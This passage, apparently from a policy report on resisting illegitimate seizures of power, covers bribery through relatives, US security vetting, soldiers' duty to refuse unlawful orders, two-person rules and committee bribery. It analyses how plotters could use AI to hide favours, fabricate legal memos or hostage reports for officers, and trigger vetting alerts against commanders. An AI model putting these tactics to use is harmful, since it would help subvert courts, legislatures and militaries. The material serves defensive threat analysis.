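All these benefits become criminal if the senator agrees to exchange an official act for them, because federal bribery law also covers benefits for other people. But that agreement is hard to prove. If four companies provide the favours months apart, each favour has an innocent explanation, and the reports may never show that one sponsor was behind them all.

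AI could make such a scheme easier to run by identifying relatives, finding plausible business reasons and keeping track of the favours. It could also reduce the number of human accomplices who might later testify. These points are inferences from how the rules work, not findings from known cases.

The scheme also has a weakness, because a benefit influences a decision only if the official knows whom to please. The more carefully the sponsor hides the connection, the more likely the senator is to miss it. Someone eventually has to explain it to the senator, and that conversation can become evidence. Investigators can also use AI to link companies and relatives, provided they have access to the ownership records and their agencies remain independent.

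A government can avoid most of these difficulties by offering public office as a reward. It can promote an officer or nominate a judge to a higher court, and conflict rules generally treat the hope of promotion as a normal part of a career. Such rewards are especially dangerous when the person seeking unlawful power already leads the government. Gift limits cannot stop them, so protection has to come from promotion boards and appointment procedures that the leader does not control.

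### Arguments with no benefit attached

Conflict rules work best against benefits that are valuable, traceable and closely tied to the official, such as shares, cash, paid travel or a job under negotiation. A $10,000 gift breaks the same rule whether a lobbyist or a language model chose the recipient.

These rules do not cover arguments. If an AI system spends weeks persuading a general that an unlawful decree is necessary, the general has gained nothing to report, return or sell. Similarly, a gift rule could have stopped the sponsors of the economics courses for judges from paying for the beachside hotel, but it would not have applied to the same lectures if the judges had paid their own way.

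Extending conflict-of-interest rules to cover arguments would mean treating beliefs like financial interests. Every official has beliefs, and many voters choose legislators because of them. An ethics office with the power to decide which beliefs resulted from improper influence could disqualify the government's opponents, and it would itself be an obvious target for capture.

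## Security vetting and continuous evaluation

*Security vetting* tries to predict whether a person could be bribed, pressured or manipulated into misusing secrets or a sensitive post. It examines the whole person, whereas conflict-of-interest rules cover particular interests, such as shares in a drone maker. It doesn't test competence or, in principle, loyalty, so a capable and patriotic colonel who owes a casino $200,000 may fail because the debt gives others leverage. In the United States, vetting covers military officers and many civilian staff, but not legislators or federal judges.

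### The US guidelines

US agencies grant and withdraw clearances under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which contains the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence. Three of the 13 guidelines bear most directly on targeted influence:

| Guideline | Concern | Warning signs | What can offset them |
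|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Foreign ties may expose a person to inducement, manipulation or pressure | A risky relationship with someone abroad; large foreign investments; unreported contacts | Casual and infrequent contact; prompt reports of approaches |
| Personal conduct | Dishonesty, or a secret that others could exploit | Lies on a security form; hidden conduct that would ruin a reputation | Correcting the lie before anyone raises it; removing the vulnerability |
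| Finances | Debt creates a need for money, and unexplained wealth may come from crime | Unpaid debts; gambling; spending beyond known income | Causes outside the person's control, such as job loss; a serious effort to repay |

Officials weigh these signs against everything else they know about the person and resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security", whereas a criminal court gives the defendant the benefit of the doubt. Even so, 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to minutes from NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and defence contractors.

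Honesty counts heavily in vetting because it makes blackmail less effective. An officer who has already told the security office about an affair has less to fear from someone who threatens to reveal it.

The directive covers loyalty in a separate guideline on allegiance, which applies to people who support unconstitutional means of overthrowing or influencing the government. This would include an officer who joined a coup plot. But the directive states that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only signs of its absence.

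### From periodic reviews to continuous evaluation

For decades the government reinvestigated people with security clearances every five or ten years. Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade* describes that interval as inadequate given rapid digital change and foreign espionage. An officer who started gambling a month after a review could go years before the next one. *Continuous evaluation* replaces those reviews with ongoing automated checks. The government calls its current programme continuous vetting.

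A records notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists checks against financial, law enforcement, credit, terrorism, foreign travel and commercial databases. Most agencies rely on the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) for investigations. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes what happens when a database produces an alert. Staff first decide whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather facts, and adjudicators decide whether the person keeps the clearance. They may also help the person fix the problem.

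The change is now largely complete for people with clearances. GAO's *Federal Workforce* records that all national security personnel were in the programme, according to the Performance Accountability Council, which runs the reform. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) explains that DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions. By then the programme, which is also expanding to federal workers in less sensitive jobs, covered 78 percent of the whole vetted workforce. The council still rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to the checks were late.

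Auditors have found that the government knows little about how well the programme works. For GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), auditors examined 305 statistics from seven agencies that together report on more than 90 percent of cleared people. They judged 63 percent of the statistics inaccurate or incomplete. The figures on continuous evaluation were among the worst:

| Average time to... | Figures examined | Inaccurate | Missing |
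|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve an alert | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Remove someone's access after a valid alert | 7 | 0 | 6 |

The second measure matters most for security, because a valid alert protects nothing while the person still has access. These figures date from mid-2024, and the workload has grown since. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* (2026) shows that alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. A quarter earlier, the council had credited the reform with a much better ability to identify and resolve problems. But its published measures mainly cover enrolment and speed, and do not include the number of compromised people found.

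### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 cleared people are compromised, and that a check flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The check catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Only 90 of the 10,089 people it flags are compromised, or about 1 in 112.

In general, let *p* be the share of people who are compromised, *s* the share of those people whom the check flags, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags. The probability that a flagged person is compromised is then

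*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When the share of people who are compromised (*p*) is tiny, reducing the false-alarm rate (*f*) helps far more than raising the detection rate (*s*). Catching all 100 compromised people instead of 90 would add ten true alarms and leave the 9,999 false ones. If the check still caught 90, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000 for a flagged person to have a 50% chance of being compromised.

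A second check makes it more likely that a flagged person is compromised, provided its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would leave 81 compromised people and about 100 innocent ones under suspicion, so 45 percent of those flagged would be compromised. But 19 of the original 100 compromised people would escape detection. Independence is also hard to achieve, because an honest officer with debts from a divorce will raise concerns in both a credit check and an interview about money.

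The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same reasoning to lie detectors. Its panel imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence gave any reason to expect. The result depended on how readily the examiner failed people:

| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail | Spies as a share of those who fail |
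|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The panel concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees. Most of the research concerned specific incidents such as mock crimes, where the questions are much clearer than "Did you ever reveal classified information?" With training, a spy might also learn to beat the test. The panel did think polygraph screening could deter some people and prompt others to confess, since both effects depend on people believing that it works. It advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

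US practice has moved some way towards that advice. The 2017 guidelines forbid officials to penalise anyone on polygraph readings alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the department cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500.

Continuous evaluation produces alarms on a similar scale. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and classed 2 percent, or about 10,000, as high-risk. Many alerts record real events, such as a missed loan payment, so they are not false in the way a failed polygraph can be, but analysts still have to find the few that matter.

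AI could help officials sort alerts, but it could also produce more of them. Route Fifty's *DOD launches 'continuous vetting'* (2021) reported that officials might add social media activity to the checks. A system that reads every cleared person's posts would have many more chances to flag an innocent post.

### Spies who passed

Several of the most damaging American spies held clearances for years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, and was arrested in 1994. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from 1985 to 2001 and also passed a polygraph. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, and the FBI never gave him a polygraph.

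Continuous evaluation might have exposed Ames sooner, because he bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a government salary. It would probably have done little to expose Montes, who acted from political conviction, took almost no money, and had agreed to help Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Montes was unusual in intending to spy from the start. Studies by the Defense Department's personnel security research centre found that most American spies had no such plan when they took their jobs, and that about a quarter went through a personal crisis, such as a divorce, in the months before they turned to espionage. These findings are the best argument for checking people continuously instead of relying on one initial investigation.

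*Changes in Espionage by Americans*, the centre's 2008 study by Katherine Herbig, found that money had not been the main motive for spying since 1990 and that divided loyalties had become more important. Financial records reveal little about divided loyalties. All these studies cover only spies who were caught, and spying differs from obeying an unlawful order, so they are only a rough guide to which officers would give in to a plotter.

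### Vetting and AI-driven approaches

Vetting is most useful against inducement, because debts, sudden wealth and foreign property leave records. It gives officers who disclose their secrets early some protection against blackmail. It offers almost no protection against persuasion by argument, which doesn't show up in credit or travel records.

The duty to report foreign contacts applies online as well as in person, but an officer will not know to report a foreign agent who uses AI to pose convincingly as an American.

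An attacker could also turn vetting against an honest officer. The guidelines list signs that foreigners are trying to make someone vulnerable as a possible reason to deny clearance, even if that person did nothing to invite them. Someone who wanted to sideline a particular commander could try to generate suspicious messages, or open fraudulent loans in the commander's name. The guidelines treat identity theft and prompt reporting as mitigating factors, so the commander should eventually be cleared, but that may come too late. The tactic would need to work for only a few days, and Homeland Security took an average of 13 days to review an alert. Jamison also quotes a contractor's complaint that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new posts. No public case shows anyone using this tactic, but it resembles provoking a judge into recusal.

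### Why legislators and judges need no clearance

The directive excludes the president, the vice president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and federal judges appointed by the president. It does not explain why, but there are strong constitutional reasons.

The Constitution sets age, citizenship and residence qualifications for members of Congress. In *Powell v. McCormack* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the House could not exclude an elected member who met them. A clearance requirement would let security officials overrule the voters. Those officials also work for the executive branch, so a president could use them to choose which legislators may scrutinise the president.

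Federal judges undergo a background check before the Senate votes on their nomination. After that they hold office for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. If judges also needed a security clearance that the executive could withdraw, the executive could use it to force a judge off any case involving classified information.

Senators file an annual financial report, but nobody otherwise monitors them for gambling debts or unexplained wealth. Legislative aides and court staff do need clearances to handle classified material, and the executive branch usually decides whether they get them. A president who cannot remove a hostile committee chair might still refuse to clear the chair's staff.

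Legislatures could reduce the danger by offering members a confidential security check. A senator who learned that a hidden debt was easy to find could deal with it before someone else exploited it. The check would have to be voluntary, and the results would have to go only to the member, because opponents could use leaked false alarms in a campaign.

### Vetting as a loyalty test

Vetting gives whoever controls it power over other people's careers, and governments have used that power against dissent. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, citing a flawed process.

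On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order revoking the security clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. A second order granted top-secret clearances for up to six months to White House staff whose background checks were incomplete. Signing a public letter has little to do with whether someone is open to bribery or blackmail, and the second order waived the checks meant to assess that risk.

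Political opponents and lawyers later lost their clearances too. One of the lawyers, Mark Zaid, had represented whistleblowers, and in December 2025 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the revocation of his clearance. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the FBI had asked senior employees during polygraph tests whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. In March 2026 a contractors' representative told NISPPAC that industry had still received no formal guidance on the January 2025 order, although some of the former officials it covered sat on company boards.

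Serving officers face a more direct threat, because an officer without a clearance cannot read the plans for most operations. Revoking a clearance can therefore remove a gatekeeper without a dismissal or a court martial. Officers who know this may keep quiet about an order they think is unlawful. Courts offer limited help, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have since been reluctant to question clearance decisions.

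Independent hearings are a better protection. Employees of defence contractors have had a right to them for 65 years. The Pentagon office that runs the hearings reviewed 1,024 draft cases against clearance holders in a year and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate, according to NISPPAC. Military personnel, including generals, have had weaker safeguards against unfair revocation, though the Pentagon was still working to give them the same protection. Extending the hearings to them would help against mistakes and vindictive superiors, but less against a president, because the hearings office reports to the Pentagon's general counsel, whom the president appoints.

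## The duty to refuse unlawful orders and military neutrality

An officer who passes every security check may still be ordered to arrest a judge or clear a parliament. Members of the armed forces have a duty to refuse an order if carrying it out would be a crime. This duty matters most when the pressure comes from a superior, because a superior has no legal authority to demand obedience to an unlawful order.

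### What the law requires

US military law presumes that orders are lawful. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, subordinates who disobey an order to perform a military duty do so at their own risk. The presumption does not cover patently illegal orders, such as an order to commit a crime. In peacetime, wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful order is punishable by up to five years in prison and a dishonourable discharge.

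Soldiers can also be convicted of a crime for obeying a *manifestly unlawful order*, which is one whose illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding. They cannot use the order as a defence. Lieutenant William Calley tried to do so after US troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai, Vietnam, in 1968. The highest US military court upheld his murder conviction in 1973, because anyone would have known that an order to kill infants and unarmed civilians was illegal. In a court brief, the National Institute of Military Justice (2026), a non-profit, traces the modern rule to the Nuremberg trials, where judges rejected the same defence from Nazi leaders.

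Many unlawful orders are not obviously unlawful. A soldier who obeys one in good faith generally has a defence, while a soldier who refuses risks conviction if a military judge later finds the order lawful. Michael New, an Army medic, refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia. A judge found the order lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge. Someone planning an abuse of power therefore benefits from making each order look plausibly lawful.

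West Germany built its post-war armed forces around the *citizen in uniform*, a soldier who keeps a citizen's rights and conscience and should understand what the army is defending. Section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act gives soldiers more grounds for refusal than US law does:

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a soldier may refuse | Unlawful orders | Orders that violate human dignity or serve no official purpose |
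| Orders a soldier must refuse | Orders to commit a crime | Orders to commit a crime |
| When obeying brings criminal liability | The soldier knew the order was unlawful, or a person of ordinary understanding would have known | The soldier knew it meant committing a crime, or this was obvious from the facts the soldier knew |
| Refusing a lawful order by mistake | Generally punishable | Excused only if the mistake was unavoidable and the soldier could not reasonably have used legal remedies instead |

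German courts have also protected refusals on grounds of conscience. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared Major Florian Pfaff, who had stopped working on a military software project because he feared it would support the Iraq war. US law, by contrast, does not recognise conscientious objection to a particular war.

### Refusal and neutrality

*Military neutrality* means that the armed forces serve whichever government lawfully holds office and take no side in party politics. The duty to refuse concerns a single act, so a soldier can decline to fire on a crowd without taking a view on who should govern. The two principles usually require the same thing. For example, obeying an order to arrest opposition leaders would violate both.

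The duty to refuse unlawful orders can conflict with military neutrality when branches of government disagree about the law and each expects the army's support. In Honduras in 2009, General Romeo Vásquez refused President Manuel Zelaya's order to help distribute ballots for a poll that the courts had ruled illegal. Zelaya dismissed him, and the Supreme Court ordered his reinstatement. Days later, soldiers seized Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. The army's chief lawyer later acknowledged that removing him from the country had been a crime.

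Vásquez could defend his refusal because a court had already ruled on the poll. Removing the president was harder to defend because it settled a political dispute by force. Officers in a constitutional dispute are safest when they decline to act and rely on a court ruling or a legislative vote instead of their own reading of the constitution.

South Korea's Constitutional Court held that President Yoon had violated the military's political neutrality by sending troops against the legislature. On that reasoning, the person who gave the orders is to blame, and soldiers who hold back from such a mission are protecting neutrality, even though their inaction helps one side.

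### South Korea, Brazil and Peru

Few South Korean officers openly defied Yoon in December 2024, and most of those who resisted did so by stalling. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his commander told him to bring lawmakers out of the National Assembly. Cho said he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to it. At the Defense Counterintelligence Command, a senior officer testified that he had asked the unit's lawyers about orders to seize the election commission's servers. The lawyers objected, and the teams sent to the commission did not carry out the seizure. The Constitutional Court credited the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens' resistance and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

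In Brazil, the refusal came earlier and from more senior officers. After losing the October 2022 election, President Jair Bolsonaro met the heads of the armed forces to discuss emergency measures that would have kept him in power. General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes of the army and Brigadier Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior of the air force declined to take part. Police and prosecutors concluded that the navy's commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, had offered Bolsonaro his forces. In September 2025, the Supreme Court convicted both Bolsonaro and Garnier of plotting a coup, sentencing Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison and Garnier to 24.

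The plotters also targeted the two commanders personally. In messages that police recovered, Bolsonaro's running mate, General Walter Braga Netto, called Freire Gomes a coward and urged an associate to make life hell for Baptista Junior and his family. Serving officers circulated an open letter to pressure the army's commander. The plotters carried out this targeted influence manually, and it failed against both men.

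When President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Peru's Congress and suspended much of the judiciary on 5 April 1992, the armed forces obeyed him. Troops surrounded the legislature, and the joint command publicly endorsed the move. Fujimori had recently gained more control over who led the services, and polls showed that about 80 percent of Peruvians approved of what he did. General Jaime Salinas and other officers tried to overthrow him that November, but they failed and went to prison.

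These cases cannot show how much the legal duty itself contributed. The Korean and Brazilian officers described their motives after the attempts had failed, when they had good reason to emphasise the law. Some may have held back only because they expected the attempt to fail. But legal doubts gave reluctant officers a respectable reason to delay, and in South Korea a delay of a few hours was enough to make the attempt fail.

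### What US service members understand

UMass Amherst (2025) reported that its Human Security Lab had polled 818 active-duty US service members and found that 80 percent understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law, even against orders. The researchers wrote in Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025) that just over 40 percent listed specific orders they would feel compelled to disobey. Harming civilians was the most common example, at 26 percent. Another 15 percent gave other examples, such as torturing prisoners.

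The results partly answer the concern, which Minnesota Lawyer (2025) attributed to some analysts, that troops cannot recognise a manifestly unlawful order. But Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, called whether troops would disobey "a murkier question" (UMass Amherst, *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*). The examples also resemble My Lai more than a seizure of power. A coup organiser needs soldiers to block a road, guard a television station or collect a computer server, and each task can look like ordinary duty.

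### The dispute over the November 2025 video

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video telling troops that they could and must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called the video seditious behaviour "punishable by DEATH". The members did not say which orders they meant, and the journalist Haley Fuller criticised the message as too vague to guide anyone.

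The Pentagon moved to punish Senator Mark Kelly, who remains subject to military law as a retired Navy captain drawing a pension. An opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes a Pentagon review, announced on 24 November, that raised the possibility of recalling him for a court martial. On 5 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings to reduce his rank and pension. The censure also covered Kelly's criticism of strikes on suspected drug boats, National Guard deployments and the firing of generals, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026). The other five lawmakers described retribution against themselves in a court filing, *Brief for Amici Curiae* (Goodlander, Crow and colleagues, 2026). Prosecutors sought to indict all six, but a grand jury refused in February (Reason, 2026).

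Kelly sued, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the punishment. PBS's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon from punishing Sen. Kelly* (2026) reported that he found officials had violated Kelly's right to free speech. In excerpts published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that courts had not extended the military's narrower speech rights beyond active duty and that legislators have especially strong protection. However, Leon thought Hegseth might have had an argument for punishing an active-duty officer, according to The Washington Times (2026).

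The government accepted that Kelly had stated the law correctly. According to the National Institute of Military Justice, it objected that in context he was urging troops to refuse particular operations he considered illegal. The institute replied that the Constitution protects true statements about public affairs whatever the speaker's motive. It also applied a test that the highest military court used in a serving soldier's case in 2008. Under that test, a court considers whether the speech belongs to an unprotected category such as incitement, whether it has a "direct and palpable" connection to the military mission, and whether punishment is justified despite the speaker's rights.

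On 24 February, the Pentagon appealed the order blocking Senator Mark Kelly's punishment, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026). States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026) reports that 73 people, including former military leaders, filed a brief supporting Kelly. At a hearing on 7 May, two of the three appeal judges seemed likely to side with him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026). The judges clashed over whether Kelly had ever told troops to disobey lawful orders, according to Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026).

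An appeal to soldiers from six members of one party can sound partisan even when it is legally correct, which is a real concern for military neutrality. But the lawmakers spoke openly, so their opponents could answer them. Retired officers are also among the few people who can publicly explain, with authority, the duty to refuse unlawful orders. If the government can punish them for doing so, serving officers will hear about that duty mostly from their own superiors.

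### Deceiving an officer about an order

The manifestly unlawful standard depends on what is obvious to the person receiving the order, and a well-informed deceiver can change that. Suppose a president wants a colonel to clear the legislature. AI could help build a separate case for each officer involved:

| What the colonel receives | Effect on the duty to refuse | Most useful reply |
|---|---|---|
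| A legal memo citing emergency powers and the colonel's own past writing | The order no longer looks obviously illegal | A lawyer outside the chain of command |
| False reports that gunmen are holding lawmakers hostage | The order looks like a lawful rescue | Checking the facts with people inside the building |
| False reports that every other commander has agreed | Refusal looks useless and dangerous | Contacting other commanders directly |

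The Brazilian plotters tried the legal approach, invoking real emergency provisions in their drafts. Bolsonaro's supporters had also long argued that Article 142 of the constitution let the armed forces settle disputes between branches of government. A Supreme Court justice rejected that reading in a provisional decision in June 2020, but the full court did not confirm this until 2024. An officer in 2022 could therefore rely on a ruling, though it was not yet final.

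False facts are harder to resist because, under both US and German law, a soldier's guilt depends largely on what he knew. A colonel who sincerely believes a false report of hostages may commit no crime by sending troops in, so the threat of prosecution does not deter him. False reports about colleagues do not make an illegal order lawful, but they exploit the fear of being the only one to refuse. Proof of identity can expose a forged order or message, but not a real commander's lies.

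Deception could also make officers refuse lawful orders. A foreign state preparing an invasion could send each commander a tailored argument that the order to defend the border is illegal. The presumption that orders are lawful guards against this, and that is a strong reason not to weaken it for military orders in general.

### Training, legal advice and written orders

Training already covers the clearest cases, and the survey suggests that most US troops have learned it. Germany's Soldiers Act goes further by requiring instruction in civic as well as international law. Neither kind of training helps much with an order that only looks lawful, so exercises would need to include false hostage reports and persuasive but wrong legal memos. Nobody has shown that such exercises would change behaviour in a real crisis, but they would at least get officers used to phoning one another before acting.

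Independent legal advice is better supported by evidence, because the South Korean lawyers objected before the troops stopped on their way to the election commission. But its independence is fragile. US law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers, yet Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force in February 2025, saying he did not want roadblocks to the president's orders. The National Institute of Military Justice's Orders Project connects service members with outside lawyers, who do not depend on the Pentagon for promotion but may lack access to classified facts and may be unreachable at night.

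A rule requiring written orders would make it harder for superiors to deny what they asked for. Much of the Korean evidence about clearing the Assembly concerns phone calls whose content participants later disputed. German civil servants who doubt an instruction must raise it with their superior, then with the next superior up. If both confirm the instruction, the civil servant can ask for written confirmation but must still refuse to commit a crime. Armies could adopt a similar procedure for orders to use force against their own legislature, courts or election officials. It would be unsuitable in combat, but a lawful operation against a parliament would seldom be too urgent for a short signed order.

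A signed order can make an unlawful act look official, so written orders work best when the officer has to show them to a lawyer before carrying them out.

### When AI systems take over soldiers' tasks

All these measures assume that a person receives the order, so they won't work if AI systems replace soldiers. The South Korean troops who stopped at the bridge had time to think and their own reasons to hesitate, but a drone fleet that simply follows instructions would have crossed it.

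One proposed replacement is *law-following AI*, which developers would train to obey the law and not just instructions. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that nobody has settled which laws such a system should follow, or how it should decide whether an action is likely to be illegal. A narrower version would only bar systems from helping to undermine the constitutional order, though someone would still have to define what counts as undermining it.

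An AI system that follows the law could not be pressured with the loss of a pension, as a colonel can, but it could be misled by the same false information. A plotter has to deceive many officers separately, and some will not go along because they are suspicious or happen to be badly informed. If every unit runs the same model, a false hostage report that misleads it in one unit will probably mislead it in the others.

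Developers cannot easily enforce limits on how officials use their systems. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid developers to retain any data, so they cannot see how their systems are used. A government can also retaliate against a supplier. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally blacklisted the AI company Anthropic, writing that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Ahmadi, 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*).

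The US has few rules on military AI. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. Forethought wants Congress to write rules into the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. These could cap how much autonomous force one person may command, limit where weapons can operate, and require logs of government AI use that count as federal records.

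## Group decisions, random case assignment and two-person rules

A cap on how much force one person may command works like older safeguards that make any single official less worth capturing. A constitution can give a decision to a group, a court can assign judges to cases at random, and an armed force can require two people to act together. Each works best when an attacker has to win people over separately.

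### When a group is harder to capture than one person

Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of capturing any one judge, and capturing one doesn't change the chance of capturing another. In a court of three, the attacker needs at least two judges for a majority. The chance of capturing exactly two is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, and the chance of capturing all three is 0.2³ = 0.008, for a total of 0.104. In a court of nine, where the attacker needs at least five, the chance is about 0.02.

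For a body with an odd number of members *n*, each captured with probability *p*, the chance of capturing a majority is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*.

| Chance of capturing each member | One member | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, each separately | 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.02 |
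| 0.2, one argument sways all or none | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4, each separately | 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.27 |
| 0.6, each separately | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.73 |

If an attacker is more likely than not to capture each member, adding members makes the attacker more likely to control the group's decision, because a large group tends to decide the way its individual members lean. Enlarging a court whose judges mostly depend on the government for promotion would therefore make its rulings more predictable for the government.

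A shared weakness removes much of the benefit of having more judges. Suppose each judge still faces a total risk of 0.2, but half of it comes from something that would sway all nine at once, such as a forged intelligence report or a slanted AI tool that every judge's staff uses. The chance of losing the majority is then about 0.10, five times what it would be if the risks were independent, and almost all of it comes from the shared half. Adding more judges would barely reduce that chance, and giving the existing judges different sources of information would help more.

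These figures also assume that everyone starts out uncommitted, but legislators seldom do, and an attacker can choose whom to approach. If a chamber would reject an emergency decree by 52 votes to 48, the attacker needs to switch only three members, and the other 97 add no protection. A *pivotal vote* is one that changes the outcome given how everyone else votes, and an attacker who can predict the count will look for members likely to cast one.

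### Two-person rules

A *two-person rule* requires two people to agree before an action can be taken. If an attacker has an independent 20 percent chance of capturing each person, the chance of capturing both and causing a wrongful act is 4 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single official. But capturing just one is enough to block the action, so the chance of wrongful obstruction rises from 20 percent to 36 percent (1 − 0.8²). The rule therefore suits actions that can safely wait.

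An instruction from the U.S. Air Force (2020) sets out a two-person concept for handling nuclear weapons, which aims to prevent anyone from tampering with a weapon alone. Both people must hold a reliability certification, understand the task well enough to notice promptly if the other does something wrong, and step in at once if that happens. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. During some maintenance work, a door has two combination locks, and no team member may know both combinations.

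Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), both officers on a missile crew must authenticate a launch order before they send the launch command. *Two-man rule*, an online reference entry from The President and the Bomb, adds that the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. The safety rules also guard against both officers on a crew acting wrongly. At least two launch centres must normally be able to monitor each missile and cancel a launch, and a command from a single centre must wait at least 30 minutes so that the others have time to stop it.

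Two-person rules do not cover the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) names the president as the sole authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers confirm that the order came from the president, but this does not test the president's judgment. They are bound to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. Someone using a false warning to prompt an order would therefore have to deceive only the president.

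The main reason for the arrangement is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts think the president would have less than ten to decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness." If a second official had to agree, an enemy could prevent retaliation by capturing or killing that official.

This argument is much weaker for a first strike, when there may be time to consult. One bill in Congress would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war, though notice alone would not give anyone a veto. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the policy to 1948 and cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with it.

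Delaying an order to send troops into a legislature or a court rarely does much harm, so such an order is closer to weapons maintenance than to nuclear retaliation. A country could require two senior commanders from different services to confirm it. One compromised commander could then block a lawful rescue, so the rule would need a quick way to replace a commander who refused, and the president alone should not choose the replacement.

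### Buying a majority for three cents

Dal Bó (2004) proved in *Bribing Voters* that bribing a committee can cost almost nothing, even though it seems as if it should cost more than bribing one person. In his example, three neighbours jointly own a green area that a developer wants to buy cheaply and build on. All three oppose the sale, which needs two votes.

Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour $10,000 in lost enjoyment. The developer privately promises each of them one cent for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if that vote turns out to be pivotal. Each neighbour then faces these results:

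| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | Gain of $0.01 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | Gain of $0.01 (the $10,000 payment cancels the loss) |
| Both yes | Loss of $10,000 | Loss of $9,999.99 |

Voting yes is a cent better in every row, so all three vote yes and the sale passes 3–0. No single vote was pivotal, so the developer owes nobody the $10,000 and pays three cents in total. The neighbours lose $30,000 between them.

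The trick works in a committee of any size unless the decision must be unanimous. Discussing the offer beforehand doesn't help, because a neighbour who promises to vote no still gains a cent by breaking the promise. The trick would not work on a single owner, who always decides the outcome and would demand the full $10,000.

Dal Bó's result depends on several assumptions:

- The buyer can see how each member voted and can make payment depend on all the votes.
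- Members care about the outcome and the money, but not about how they themselves vote.
- Members cannot make binding agreements with one another.
- Members believe that the buyer would pay the large sum if it fell due.
- Nobody else is bidding for their votes.

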